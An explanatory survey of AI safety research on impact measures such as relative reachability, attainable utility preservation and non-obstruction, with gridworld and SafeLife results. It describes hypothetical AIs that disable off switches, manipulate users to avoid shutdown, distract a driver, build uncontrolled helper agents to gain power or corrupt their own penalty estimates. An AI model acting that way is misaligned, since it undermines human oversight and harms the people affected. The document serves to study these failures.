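Armstrong and Levinstein propose removing the AI's intended output from the comparison. A random source produces a message when the AI is off, so any message O has some chance of appearing whether the AI is on or off. The reasoner then compares worlds in which the AI sent O with worlds in which the random source sent the same O. In the formula, P(g | X, b) becomes P(g | X, b, O), and the same change applies to the "off" case.

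If O is "the car is pink", the owner's surprise is no longer evidence of the AI, because a pink car from any other source would surprise an owner just as much. The trick now increases the measured impact, since an ordinary painter would not play it. Self-replicating paint also increases it. But if O describes every molecule of the paint, the random source would have produced the same tiny machines, so their copying does not add to the measured impact.

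In the breakfast case, such an exemption also lets the cook choose the menu for its political effects. If O is "biscuits", Charlie votes for Bob whoever served them, so the measure does not count the election result as impact. Armstrong and Levinstein accept that the exempt output can still be very dangerous, and claim only that the method blocks the AI's other routes of influence.

Their scheme for aiming a laser at an asteroid uses two AIs, each of which assumes that the other is off. A reader of *High impact from low impact* (Armstrong, 2015) pointed out that an AI that expects the laser to miss might ignore any harm due after the asteroid hits. It could run a Ponzi scheme to buy computing hardware, and sell only to people who would not withdraw their money before the impact. Armstrong's follow-up, *High impact from low impact continued*, describes what it calls a critical flaw. One AI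 could build a robot that gives the right coordinate if the other AI is off and does something else if the other AI is on. The penalty assumes that the other AI is off, but it is on, so the penalty doesn't cover what the robot actually does.

### Problems that remain open

The comparison between "on" and "off" can fail. Armstrong and Levinstein note that if the start signal doesn't work, people will probably try again. Charlie then gets an AI cook in both worlds, and the records are the same in both, whatever the cook does. They suggest making the AI ignore later attempts to start it, but leave the details to other work.

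An AI that can modify itself might also corrupt the estimates that R depends on. Armstrong and Levinstein argue that a commitment to low impact should give the AI a reason to keep them sound, but they do not find this fully reassuring. For example, if the designers define the estimates as the output of a particular machine, the AI can change the machine. They also expect an agent to try to change any goal that is not a utility function over outcomes, and a penalty of this kind is not such a function.

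Many low-impact AIs may together have a large impact. Armstrong and Levinstein would make each AI indifferent to the others, but they call this a patch. They would prefer a proof that no further problems exist, because people stop patching "when we can no longer think of reasons it is unsafe", whether or not the design is safe.

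## The vase and the box: impact as lost options in small test worlds

Carrying a vase across a room moves more matter than knocking it over and breaking it, but the vase can be carried back. Between about 2017 and 2020, AI safety researchers built impact measures on this difference. These measures compare what an agent could still bring about after an action with what it could have brought about under the baseline. Like measures of physical change, they don't require anyone to list what people value, but they give little weight to changes the agent can easily undo.

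### Four small tests

The researchers tried these measures in gridworlds, simulated rooms divided into squares where an agent moves one square at a time. In the simplest test, a vase stands on a robot's shortest path across the room. The robot earns its reward for reaching the far side, so it walks through the vase, although a detour would add only a few steps.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, contrast this with a robot that has to make an omelette. Breaking a vase and breaking an egg are both irreversible, so a flat ban on irreversible actions would save the vase but rule out the omelette. A penalty can instead outweigh the few steps saved by walking through the vase without outweighing the reward for the omelette.

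In the box test, a box blocks the robot's way to the goal. The robot can push the box down into a corner, or take a slightly longer route and push it to the right. Strictly speaking, both pushes are irreversible, but only the push into the corner leaves the box stuck for good. After pushing the box to the right, the robot can push it back, but it then stands on the other side of the box and can't restore the exact starting position.

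The other two tests involve conveyor belts. In the first, a dish of sushi travels towards a hungry customer. The robot can reach its goal in the same number of steps whether or not it takes the dish off the belt, and it should leave the dish alone. In the second, the earlier offsetting example, the robot should take a vase off the belt and leave it off.

### Two measures with one form

A simple measure of lost options is how hard it is to return to the baseline state. But this "unreachability" reaches its maximum after any irreversible action, so breaking a hundred vases is penalized no more than breaking one. In the box test, both pushes get the full penalty, so the robot has no reason to avoid the corner.

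Relative reachability solves this by checking every state instead of one. Write s for the state after the agent has acted, b for the baseline state, and reach(s, x) for how easily the agent can get from s to some state x. If the quickest route takes n steps, reach(s, x) is γ to the power n, where γ is 1 or slightly less. If there is no route, it is 0. With N possible states:

relative reachability = (1/N) × sum over all states x of max(reach(b, x) − reach(s, x), 0)

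The "max" means that only losses count. A state that has become easier to reach adds nothing.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, use goals instead of states. The designer supplies K auxiliary goals, each of which gives every state a reward. V_i(s) is the attainable utility of goal i, the most reward the agent could collect from s if it pursued that goal. Attainable utility preservation, or AUP, penalises the average change:

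AUP penalty = (1/K) × sum over all goals i of |V_i(b) − V_i(s)|

The vertical bars mean that gains count as well as losses. The auxiliary goals can be random and need not include anything people want. Turner and colleagues give the example of a factory robot that breaks an expensive machine. The damage interferes with every goal that involves using the machine, probably including the one the designers should have specified. A robot that keeps many arbitrary goals attainable may therefore keep the right one attainable too.

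Krakovna and colleagues point out that both measures are weighted differences between what the agent can achieve from b and what it can achieve from s:

impact = sum over x of w_x × f(V_x(b) − V_x(s))

For relative reachability, x is a state, the weight w_x is 1/N, and f counts only losses. For AUP, x is a goal, the weight is 1/K, and f is the absolute value of the change. If each goal gives a reward of 1 for reaching one state and 0 otherwise, V_x is the reachability of that state, provided the agent can collect the reward only once.

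### A box on five squares

Suppose a box can stand on any of five squares in a row, numbered 1 to 5. At each step the robot can push the box one square left or right, or leave it. Square 5 is a corner, and a box in the corner stays there. The box starts on square 4, where it blocks a doorway that the robot has to clear. In the baseline it stays on square 4. Let γ be 0.9.

When the box is on square 4, the reachabilities of squares 1 to 5 are 0.729, 0.81, 0.9, 1 and 0.9. If the robot pushes the box left to square 3, they become 0.81, 0.9, 1, 0.9 and 0.81. Only squares 4 and 5 are harder to reach, by 0.1 and 0.09, so relative reachability is 0.19/5 = 0.038. If the robot pushes the box into the corner, the reachabilities of squares 1 to 4 fall to 0, and relative reachability is 3.439/5 = 0.688.

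In this example, AUP uses one random goal, which gives rewards of 0.2, 0.9, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.3 per step while the box is on squares 1 to 5. Each step counts 0.9 times as much as the one before. The best plan from square 4 is to move the box to square 2 and leave it there, which is worth 8.25. From square 3, the same plan is worth 8.5. From the corner, the robot can only collect 0.3 per step, worth 3 in total. Compared with square 4, the value therefore changes by 0.25 for the left push and 5.25 for the corner.

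Reward units are arbitrary, so Turner and colleagues divide the penalty by the reward the agent could attain after doing nothing. Here that is 8.25, which gives a penalty of about 0.03 for the left push and 0.64 for the corner. This is close to the result for relative reachability, even though nobody chose the goal with corners in mind.

The weight m can vary widely without changing the robot's choice. Suppose the corner push has a task score of 1, the left push scores 0.95 because it takes slightly longer, and doing nothing scores 0. With relative reachability as the penalty, the robot pushes the box left at any m between about 0.08 and 25. In the data-centre case, no value of m led the AI to choose ordinary cooling.

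The example works well because five squares describe everything in this world. If a state included the position of every molecule of air, each push would make a different set of exact states reachable, and the problem with the weather would return.

### What happened in the gridworlds

Krakovna and colleagues trained agents by trial and error with different combinations of measure and baseline. They repeated each run 20 times and scored the results from 0, for the undesired behaviour, to 1, for the best possible performance.

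In the box test, agents with no penalty scored 0, and so did agents with the unreachability penalty, whatever the baseline. Agents with relative reachability or an attainable-utility penalty scored close to 1.

In the sushi test, the agents' behavior depended on the baseline. When the researchers used the starting state as the baseline, agents with either of the two newer measures took the sushi off the belt before the customer could eat it. This preserved the robot's options, because once the customer has eaten the sushi, the robot can no longer reach any state that contains it. With an inaction baseline, the customer eats the sushi in the comparison too, so the agents left it alone.

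In the test world with the vase on a belt, agents using the usual discounted form of relative reachability put the vase back on the belt when the baseline was inaction since the start. The stepwise baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing from that moment, prevented this under every measure. But it can miss delayed effects. If a robot drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still intact at the first comparison, and by the time it breaks, the baseline already includes the breakage. The agent therefore has to project what would happen if it acted and if it did nothing, and compare the two over time.

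Krakovna and colleagues chose the weight for each penalty by trying eight values from 0.1 to 300 and keeping the one that did best on a score the agents never saw. The experiments show that a suitable weight existed in each world, but a designer who didn't know which side effects to look for could not have found it this way.

Turner and colleagues ran tests with the box and the vase on the belt, and added three more: a person pacing across the robot's path, a pallet moving towards a person, and an off switch. An AUP agent with 30 random goals and a perfect model of each world passed all five. The version of relative reachability they tested failed the off switch and vase tests. They expected it to pass all five if it used the stepwise baseline and counted gains, so the result is stronger evidence for those two choices than for random goals. Five random goals were enough to pass the box test.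 If the attainable utilities of different goals were unrelated, a designer would probably have to draw an enormous number of goals to find one that protected the box.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, derived a similar measure from a different starting point. They argue that side effects matter because people may later want the agent to do something else in the same place. They therefore rewarded the agent for keeping possible future tasks achievable, but only tasks that would have been achievable under the baseline. In a world without randomness, this produces the same incentives as relative reachability.

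In one of their tests, the agent had to collect coins that disappear when picked up, with boxes in the way. An agent rewarded only for being able to return to the start lost that reward once it picked up the first coin, and then pushed boxes against walls as freely as an agent with no such reward. The future-task agent went around the boxes. But with three coins and three boxes, the exact calculation ran out of memory. An agent that used a neural network to estimate the result still caused about one side effect per episode, compared with three for an agent with no extra reward.

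### From dozens of states to billions

SafeLife, whose still and randomly changing worlds appeared in the data-centre case, provided a much larger test, with billions of possible states in each world. It is based on the Game of Life, in which each cell on a grid lives or dies according to how many of its neighbours are alive. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) rewarded agents for building grey patterns or removing red cells. The worlds also contained fragile green patterns that didn't affect the reward. The side-effect score measured how much the green cells at the end of a run differed from how they would have developed without the agent.

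Learning many random goals would have taken too long, so the researchers used only one. An agent wandered at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to compress the agent's observations into a single number, which became the auxiliary goal. A second network trained for a million steps to learn how well an agent could pursue that goal. The AUP agent then trained for 3.9 million steps on most tasks, with a penalty that gradually increased. The table compares it with an agent that used the same learning algorithm without a penalty.

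| Task | Side effects, as a share of the unpenalised agent's | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, still world | 28% | Higher |
| Remove red cells, still world | About 75% | About the same |
| Build patterns, still world with more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns, new cells appearing at random | 39% | 11% higher |

The researchers also tested a penalty on physical change, which counted the cells that differed from the starting state. In the still worlds it prevented side effects well, and on two tasks it did better than AUP, but its agents always earned less reward. In the world with random new cells, they wandered and usually earned nothing. This is the most direct experimental comparison between physical change and lost options, but the two penalties also used different baselines. The physical penalty used the starting state, which the sushi test had already shown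 to be a poor choice in a changing world, while AUP used inaction.

The improvement in reward was unexpected, because SafeLife's creators had suspected that avoiding side effects must make an agent worse at its task. Turner and colleagues suggest that the penalty may have happened to guide the agents towards useful behaviour while they were learning. They also found that four or eight auxiliary goals worked worse than one, the opposite of the pattern in the gridworlds, and they could not explain it. When they made the penalty much heavier, the agents stopped moving.

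The main results come from agents in worlds they had trained on, with eight worlds in each training set. Side effects tended to increase as the researchers added worlds, but even the worst AUP setting caused fewer side effects than the unpenalised agent at every number of worlds they tried.

### Why gains count

AUP penalises an agent for becoming more able as well as less able, and Turner and colleagues use the off switch to explain why. Suppose the designers are about to shut the agent down to correct its goal. Once it is off, it can achieve nothing, so every attainable utility is low in the baseline. If the agent disables the switch, all of them are higher than in the baseline. A measure that counts only losses would show no impact, whereas AUP's penalty would be very large.

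The same reasoning applies to power in general. Money, computing hardware and access to other people's accounts are useful for almost any goal. An agent that acquires them raises its attainable utility for most goals, including random ones, and AUP penalises the increase. An agent that needs a little money for its task can still earn it, but has a reason not to take more. Turner later included this line of work in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022).

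The off-switch experiments support the argument. Krakovna and colleagues measured each agent's impact against what would have happened if it had done nothing from the start. Agents penalised only for losing options disabled the switch, while those penalised for gaining or losing options left it alone.

However, the comparison must extend far enough into the future. Suppose an auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays on, γ is 0.996, and the agent has two steps in which to disable the switch. Disabling it now is worth 250. Doing nothing now is worth 249, because the agent could still disable it on the next step. The penalty is therefore only 1, although the real choice is between 250 and being shut down. An AUP agent that compared single steps failed the test. The version that passed compared the results of disabling the switch and doing nothing several steps later,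 by which time the agent that did nothing had been shut down.

Penalising gains discourages useful work, which often makes more things possible. A robot that repairs a broken lift makes every floor easier to reach, and AUP counts this as impact. Lindner and colleagues conclude that current impact measures still need some notion of which effects are good.

An agent may also be able to get around the penalty by building a second agent that it doesn't control, as Naiff and Goel explain. The penalty covers only what the first agent can do, so the second can acquire power without increasing the penalty. Persuading a person to act on the agent's behalf could work the same way. This loophole doesn't directly defeat a measure that counts only losses, but such a measure lets the first agent acquire the power on its own. A powerful enough agent could then change the world drastically while keeping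 every option it started with.

### Later uses

The design in Nayebi's 2025 paper, described earlier for its five weighted terms, uses a form of AUP as the fourth. The paper concerns corrigible agents, which let people correct them or shut them down. Its assistant can't observe the true state of the world, so the penalty compares its beliefs before and after an action:

penalty = (1/k) × sum over k functions of |expected value before − expected value after|

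One function might equal 1 if the off switch works and 0 if it doesn't. If an action lowers the assistant's confidence that the switch works from 99% to 90%, that function adds 0.09 to the sum. The formula treats doing nothing as leaving the world unchanged, so in a world that changes by itself, it would have the same problem as the starting-state baseline in the sushi test.

Nayebi's results are theorems, not experiments. For language models, Nayebi suggests estimating the penalty from changes in a model's internal representations. Agents that use tools for hours would need richer training data.

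*Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) traces research from relative reachability to current work on language-model agents, where researchers have mostly studied risky actions during evaluation. For example, one test replaces real tools with simulated ones, so dangerous actions have no consequences. Other systems block hard-to-reverse actions before the agent can take them. Two other papers cite relative reachability: *Can You Undo It?* (2026), on classifying agents' actions by reversibility, and *SecondChance* (2026), on how reliably agents recover from errors.

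The office test in *Task Success Is Not Enough* checks whether an agent's changes were authorised, not whether they can be undone. Still, about half of the 337 runs with unauthorised changes affected someone outside the workspace, for instance through an email to a customer, which the agent may be unable to take back. When the researchers told three models to get confirmation first, unauthorised changes fell by 52% to 71%, but the share of completed tasks also fell, by 13 to 17 percentage points.

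### Whose options?

Relative reachability and AUP, as their designers tested them, both measure what the agent can do. In the gridworlds this was a reasonable substitute for measuring what people can do, because a vase the agent breaks is broken for people too. The substitution works only while the agent and the people have similar abilities and knowledge. Turner and colleagues note that their method does not assume or model another agent in the world.

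The substitution fails even in the five-square world. That world could also have a bedroom whose only door is beside square 3, with someone inside who isn't strong enough to push the box. When the robot clears its own doorway by pushing the box left from square 4 to square 3, that person can't get out. The robot can push the box back in one step, so relative reachability is still 0.038 and the scaled AUP penalty is still about 0.03.

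We can also compute relative reachability for the person, counting only the two places where they could be, the bedroom and the hall, and taking γ as 1. The left push puts one of these out of reach, so its impact is 0.5. The corner push leaves the bedroom door clear, so its impact is 0. The left push is therefore worse for the person, although it looks better when the designer counts the robot's options.

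Knowledge matters as well as strength. A robot that locks the bedroom with a code only it knows keeps all of its own options, while people can no longer get in. This mismatch probably grows with the agent's abilities, since a more capable agent can reverse more changes that people can't.

Nayebi's off-switch function is a partial exception, because people can use a working switch. But it protects only the option of turning the assistant off, and the assistant judges from its own beliefs whether that option remains. To protect people's other options, a designer would need to measure what people can achieve, which requires a model of their abilities and knowledge.

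## Distant stars and a driver near a cliff: impact as change in what people can get

The person the robot shut in the bedroom suffered a loss that we can't measure by counting the robot's own options. The value-based conception of impact starts from that loss. In *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact* (2019), Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout, argues that researchers, Turner included, had been asking how different the world becomes when they should have asked how big a deal the change is to someone. Turner calls the resulting account attainable utility theory.

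Suppose something jumbles a group of stars that nobody on Earth could ever reach. This would be a vast change in the state of the world, but it would matter to no one. Losing one's keys barely changes the physical world, yet it can ruin a day. Turner had earlier thought impact was closely related to changes in the identity of objects, such as a vase becoming a red vase. Lost keys are a counterexample to that idea too, because they are still keys. Turner's other counterexamples include failing an important exam and going blind.

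The theory amounts to a subtraction:

impact on a person = how well they can do after the event − how well they could do before it

Say a woman wants to reach her father's hospital bed before visiting hours end, and has a 95% chance of doing so. If she loses her car keys and has to take the bus, her chance drops to 60%, an impact of −0.35. When distant stars move, her chance stays at 95%, so the impact is 0.

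The stars score 0 because she has no wishes about them, not because they are far away. In another of Turner's thought experiments, people learn that humans are being tortured on a distant planet. Someone who wants nobody to suffer anywhere is worse off by their own standards, even if they can do nothing about it.

Relative reachability, the measure of lost states from the vase and box tests, can greatly overstate the impact of jumbling the distant stars. If its states include the stars' positions, then after the jumbling the agent can't reach any of the states it could otherwise have reached, because each has the stars in their old places. The penalty is then at its maximum, so ruining the Earth, except for what the agent itself needs to survive, could not score any higher.

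### A bonus before and after physics

Turner also compares getting a $20,000 bonus with no idea what matter is made of to getting it with an ordinary modern education, and predicts that the two will feel the same. If the feeling came from a mental calculation about the contents of the world, it should change when a person's beliefs about those contents change.

An "ontological crisis" is the state of a person who decides, for example, that love can't exist because there are only particles. Turner recalls going through one and being unsure what was a big deal until it ended. Turner uses this against the view that people calculate impact from a fixed everyday description, in terms of money, cars and people, that doesn't change when they learn physics. If the description were fixed, feelings of impact should stay the same during the crisis. Attainable utility theory can explain both cases. The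 bonus buys the same things whatever it is made of, but a person in the crisis no longer knows whether anything is worth getting.

The second half of this argument relies on one person's memory. The argument also concerns how people judge impact, so it is a weak objection to an AI that tracks coarse variables such as air pressure in Dhaka. Those variables keep their meaning when physics changes, and nobody proposed them as a description of human feelings.

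### Value-specific and general impact

Turner uses "value impact" for events that matter only to agents with particular goals, and "objective impact" for events that matter to agents in general, whatever their goals. The terms "value-specific impact" and "general impact" are less likely to mislead, because "objective" suggests that the second kind is the same for everyone, and it isn't.

Turner imagines robots that care only about collections of pebbles. All their pebbles turn into obsidian blocks, which they consider worthless. This is a catastrophe for the robots, but humans would just find it curious. An asteroid striking the Earth, however, would be terrible for both humans and any visiting robots, because those it killed or destroyed could no longer collect pebbles or do anything else.

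Many events have both kinds of impact. A promotion may give someone the position they always wanted, which is a value-specific impact, and a higher salary, which would help with almost any goal.

General impact still depends on where an agent is and what it can do. The asteroid does not affect a robot that stayed at home. If the sea covers a forest, deer can no longer survive there but fish can. Turner also sets aside agents that rate all outcomes equally. Nothing has an impact on them, but they would also have little reason to act.

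### Venus warms by one degree

Under attainable utility theory the stars are irrelevant, but a designer might have a good reason to penalise an AI for moving them. *Low impact versus low side effects* (Armstrong, 2017) explains why, using the example of two AIs looking for a cure for cancer. Each AI is penalised for shifting a long list of variables away from a baseline, and each variable has its own weight. One variable is the average surface temperature of Venus, which rises by one degree while the AI works.

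An AI meant to avoid bad side effects should give Venus's temperature a tiny weight, because people would gladly accept a slightly warmer Venus in exchange for the cure. For a low-impact AI, causing the same warming would be a disaster. Only an immensely powerful AI could affect something so distant and massive, so the attempt to limit its impact would have failed completely. Armstrong would therefore probably give Venus more weight than anything on Earth. If the cure is worth 100 points, the AI goes ahead with a plan that warms Venus by a degree when the weight is 0.01 per degree, but not when it is 10,000.

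The warming of Venus serves here as a warning sign. It takes nothing from anyone, so its impact under attainable utility theory is about zero. But the presence of an AI able to heat a planet could reduce people's prospects. A measure of those prospects would detect the danger only if it could trace how the AI might use such power, while the warming can be treated as a warning without working that out.

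The two AIs also have different baselines. The low-impact AI can always match its baseline by doing nothing. The other AI's baseline might be a world with no cancer and no terrible side effects, which may be out of its reach. It then has to choose among ways of falling short, and people may not like its choice. In Armstrong's example, the AI takes control of every human brain. This moves a few variables away from the baseline, such as the amount of metal in people's heads, but the AI can then direct everyone's behaviour to keep all the others close to it.

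### Explaining a feeling and designing a penalty

In the comments under Turner's post, the AI safety researcher Daniel Filan questioned the method. Filan would design a low-impact AI by starting from situations in which a system might do something undesirably drastic and looking for what they have in common. This seemed more promising to him than analysing what the English word "impact" means. Turner replied that his approach was mostly a choice about how to explain the idea, since people's intuitions about impact happen to be clear and lead to the right aim. He added that discussing test cases without first knowing the aim tends to mix up separate concerns.

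Some readers of the preceding post in the series, *Attainable Utility Theory*, did not share those intuitions. One described a taxi driver who doesn't mind where the next passenger is going. The address determines everything the driver does for the next hour but doesn't change how well the driver can do, and it still seemed like a large impact to this reader. Another imagined a planet of aliens whose joys and sufferings exactly cancel out by the observer's moral standards. The observer can't affect the planet and then learns that something vaporised it long ago, news that still felt like a big deal to that reader.

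Turner answered that both cases feel like learning a fact, which is not the feeling the theory describes. Turner also conceded that readers could probably find cases where their feelings didn't match the theory, and agreed with a reader who suspected that the central claim was a tautology. Turner thought the claim was valuable because earlier work on impact had hardly acknowledged that people want an AI to leave them able to get what they want.

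If Turner can reclassify every counterexample as a different feeling, the theory explains little about psychology. It is still a substantive proposal about design, because a penalty meant to protect people's prospects will differ from one meant to protect vases. But Filan is right that we can only learn whether the penalty works by examining cases. At the end of the series, Turner was 95% confident that the theory describes how people feel impact, but only 65% confident that some version of AUP, the penalty from the gridworld tests, would solve side-effect problems for AIs less capable than humans in a very wide range of real tasks.

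### Does the measure need the values it was meant to replace?

A penalty on reducing "what people can get" seems to require a list of human values, which impact measures were meant to avoid needing. Turner had earlier given this as a reason to keep values out of the measure. If an AI has learned the wrong values, a penalty based on those values will be wrong in the same places and won't correct the error. And if the AI had a reliable measure of how much its actions help or harm people's values, designers could simply tell it to do what helps and wouldn't need a separate penalty.

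Krakovna has suggested a less demanding standard, which allows an impact measure to use information about values as long as the measure is easier to build than a full account of them. One source of this information is the state in which the AI finds the world. If a vase stands unbroken in the middle of a busy room, people have probably been walking around it, so an AI can infer without asking that they care about it.

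Another option is to limit general impact. If money, health and freedom of movement help with nearly every goal, an AI could protect people's ability to pursue goals in general without knowing which goals they have. AUP uses random goals to apply this idea to the agent's own abilities.

The designer still has to decide which goals to include and how much weight to give each one. Krakovna objects that goals drawn at random over the real world would mostly reward particular arrangements of air molecules, and few would have anything to do with human life. A penalty based on them would bring back the problem with the weather. Choosing goals about things people notice helps, but it draws on knowledge of what people care about.

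Averaging over many goals also understates harm that is concentrated in one of them. Suppose a designer lists 1,000 goals, one of which is to hear the music of the past. An AI erases every recording and score, so people's ability to achieve that goal falls from 0.9 to 0. The average falls by only 0.0009. A small tax that lowers people's ability to achieve every goal by 0.01 lowers the average by 0.01, about eleven times as much, even though most people would prefer the tax.

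The agent-neutral version can therefore detect an AI that takes away most of what people can do, because such a loss affects nearly every goal at once, but it can't be relied on to protect any particular thing people love. Turner mostly aimed to detect that kind of broad loss, and conjectured that catastrophes caused by misaligned AI tend to come from the AI seeking power.

### The driver who has not seen the cliff

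In Turner's account, people feel impact when they change their minds about how well they can get what they want. Penalising an AI for causing this feeling would be dangerous, as Turner illustrates with a driver heading for a cliff. If the driver keeps thinking, they will realise where the road leads and lower their estimate of their own prospects. An AI that wants to keep that estimate high would therefore have reason to distract them.

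Suppose the driver wants to get home safely. If they notice the cliff, they can brake and take a rough mountain track, which gives them a 90% chance of succeeding.

| | Driver's estimate of getting home | Actual chance of getting home |
|---|---|---|
| The AI lets the driver think | 99% at first, then 90% | 90% |
| The AI distracts the driver | 99% | 0% |

A penalty for lowering the estimate would be 0.09 for leaving the driver alone and zero for the distraction. A penalty based on the actual chance would get this right, but only if it accounts for what the driver knows. The brakes work in both cases, so a measure that assumed a perfectly informed driver would give 90% in both rows until it was too late to stop.

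The example was a reply to John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, who had raised a deeper problem. People's preferences concern things in their own picture of the world, and some of those things may not exist. Suppose someone believes in ghosts and wants them to be happy. An AI that protects this person's expectation of being able to make ghosts happy has a reason to encourage the illusion, while one that tries to protect the ghosts' actual happiness has nothing to protect. An AI might instead learn how the believer would want to revise their picture of the world, and perhaps find that they mostly wanted to honour dead relatives. But then it has to predict what they would want after changing their mind.

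The same gap appears with things that do exist. Wentworth develops the argument in *The Pointers Problem*, where an AI tries to learn someone's values by asking them to rank possible worlds from pictures. In one of these worlds, a genocide is taking place in a country that gets little attention. Unless the AI already considers the genocide important enough to point out, the person probably won't notice it and will rank that world about as high as one without it. *The pointers problem distilled* adds that some of what people value, such as other people's inner experience of happiness, is impossible to observe, and more pictures would not help with that.

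Turner accepted that the theory was not yet precise enough to be an AI's explicit objective. AUP avoids the problem of estimates by measuring the agent's abilities rather than the driver's beliefs. But distracting one driver hardly changes what the agent can do, so AUP might not prevent it.

### Non-obstruction

In 2020 Turner proposed a test that uses what people would actually achieve. An AI is non-obstructive for a set of goals if, for every goal P in the set:

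V_P(on) ≥ V_P(off)

V_P is how well a person would do at a goal P if they pursued it in their own way, with the AI on or off. Switching on the AI must not make the person do worse at any goal they might have, including goals they don't have now.

Turner illustrates this with a game. If the AI stays off, the person can choose donuts or dogs. If they switch it on, it chooses for them, and it can also choose pancakes, which they couldn't get without it. Suppose it always chooses pancakes. Someone who rates pancakes at 1, dogs at 0.6 and donuts at 0.2 gains 0.4 by switching it on. Someone who rates dogs at 1 and pancakes at 0.3 loses 0.7. An AI that always chose dogs would also leave people who prefer donuts worse off. To avoid obstructing anyone, the AI has to let the outcome depend on what the person wants, most simply by leaving the choice to them.

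The test therefore rules out an AI that takes over the world to serve its user's present values, because the user would lose if those values changed. It also treats many kinds of manipulation as obstruction. For example, an AI's advice obstructs a shopper if it leads them to buy blue shoes whatever they originally wanted.

The words "in their own way" make V_P depend on how this person would actually pursue P, given their intelligence and information. The distracted driver gets home 0% of the time with the AI on and 90% of the time with it off, so the AI obstructs them, however confident they feel. The same AI might be non-obstructive for someone clever enough to see through the distraction, because they would lose nothing.

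Nobody can write down how a real person would pursue every possible goal, and Turner offers non-obstruction as a way to analyse AI systems, not as an objective to program. The set of goals also has to be chosen with some care, because switching on any AI obstructs the goal of never switching one on, and most people would want an AI to obstruct a torturer.

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, prove a version of the idea for an AI that a person can ask to shut down. In their example, a chatbot trained to keep its user talking might manipulate the user into not asking it to stop, or open a new window when they do ask. An obedient AI shuts down whenever the person asks. A vigilant person asks whenever they should expect, given their information, that shutdown is better than letting the AI continue. An AI is non-obstructive here if the person does at least as well as if it had shut down.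 They prove that an AI is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if it is non-obstructive for every change in the person's values and behaviour that leaves them vigilant.

An AI can do what its user wants and still fail the test. Carey and Everitt describe a chatbot that manipulates its user into giving the wrong instruction, then does the opposite. It has worked out what the user values, so it shuts down whenever it should. But if the user's values change and they just want it to obey, its expected value to them is −1, compared with 0 for shutting down.

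Vigilance requires people to draw the right conclusion from the information they have, but that information may be poor. Suppose an AI is worth +1 to its user on 90% of days and −5 on the other 10%, and shutting it down is worth 0. A user who can't tell the days apart should expect 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 from letting it run, so they count as vigilant even if they never stop it. If they were warned on the bad days, they could shut it down each time and raise the average to 0.9. An obedient AI that withholds the warning is still non-obstructive, because it is compared with shutdown, not with what a better-informed user could achieve.

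The test also permits an AI to make itself indispensable, since a vigilant person has no reason to shut down something they can't do without. Carey and Everitt rule this out with a third condition, caution, which requires that shutting the AI down never leaves the person below a neutral level of expected utility. But the definitions of both caution and vigilance include the person's true preferences. Carey and Everitt point out that designers with access to those preferences could build an AI to satisfy them, and would have much less need for instructions. They suggest approximations, such as training the AI to explain the consequences of its plans, or having AI advisers debate a plan's merits in front of the person deciding whether to stop it.

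## A world that changes too fast to follow: impact as lost understanding and control

In most cases so far, one AI does something that people could identify afterwards, such as breaking a vase or distracting a driver. People can also lose the ability to steer events when no single action stands out. Christiano raised this possibility in 2018, in comments on a post where Turner listed what a good impact measure should do.

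Turner asked for an example of a terrible future with low "objective impact", meaning impact measured without reference to human values. Christiano replied with the kind of failure he thinks most likely, in which increasingly powerful AI makes the world change faster and become more complex. People understand less and less about what is happening or how to improve it. They have to rely on AI to achieve anything, so they no longer choose what kind of future they get. This might end in a sudden catastrophe, but Christiano thinks the world is more likely to go wrong gradually, over months or years.

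The future Christiano hopes for also involves a lot of change, with AI helping people enforce agreements on dangerous technology, build safer AI and improve their institutions. He asked in what sense the terrible futures have a higher objective impact than this one. Measuring physical change doesn't answer his question, because both kinds of future could contain the same number of new factories and machines. Penalising AI for gaining power doesn't clearly distinguish them either, since an AI that enforces treaties needs a lot of power.

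Christiano thought low impact would suit a different situation, in which people could transform the world quickly, have all decided not to, and mainly worry about doing it by accident. He considered that situation unlikely.

### A thousand small changes a week

Turner replied that low impact would still help, because events would slow down if each AI could push the world only a small amount in a given direction. A good measure would also ensure that many AIs together had no more impact than the sum of their individual budgets. Turner also hoped that low-impact AIs could help with the rest of the alignment problem by answering technical questions, but conceded that using their answers would not obviously be low impact.

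Suppose a city uses AI systems to run its buses, water supply, building permits and loans. Each system is allowed to change one rule a week, and an analyst needs an hour to work out what a change does. Ten analysts working 40 hours a week can follow 400 changes. With 100 systems, they keep up easily. With 1,000 systems, they leave 600 changes a week unexamined, or 31,200 a year, even though every system stays within its limit.

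A stricter limit does slow the rate of change, as Turner claimed. If each system may make only one change a fortnight, the unexamined changes fall from 600 a week to 100. But the city loses this gain if it doubles the number of systems. The important comparison is between the total number of changes and the number people can follow, and a limit on each system doesn't control the total.

Whether separate impact budgets limit the systems' combined impact depends on the baseline. Suppose the systems start one after another, and each measures its impact against a world with only the earlier ones running. If impact is a distance, the combined impact can't exceed the sum of the individual impacts, just as a walk in several stages can't end farther from home than the total length of the stages. But if each system's baseline is a world with all the others running, the sum can be far smaller than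 the combined impact. In the earlier example of two AIs that would each take over if the other stopped, each AI's measured impact was near zero, whatever they did together.

Even a correct sum may be a poor measure of understanding, because one rule can alter the effects of another. A hundred systems form 4,950 pairs, and a thousand form 499,500, so the analysts would have about a hundred times as many pairs to check. The total change to the city could stay within its budget while nobody could predict what would happen if the council cancelled a rule. Turner's budgets would give people time, but they don't distinguish changes people can follow from those they can't.

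### How society could stop depending on people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes in more detail how people could lose their influence without any sudden takeover. It argues that large social systems serve people because people deliberately control them, for instance by voting and choosing what to buy, and because the systems can't function without people's work and cooperation. AI could weaken both that control and the systems' dependence on people.

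Firms need workers, and workers spend their wages on things they want. If AI can do almost all work more cheaply, wages fall and people have less influence over what firms produce. Firms may also let AI make their investment and management decisions, because waiting for a person to decide would put them behind their competitors.

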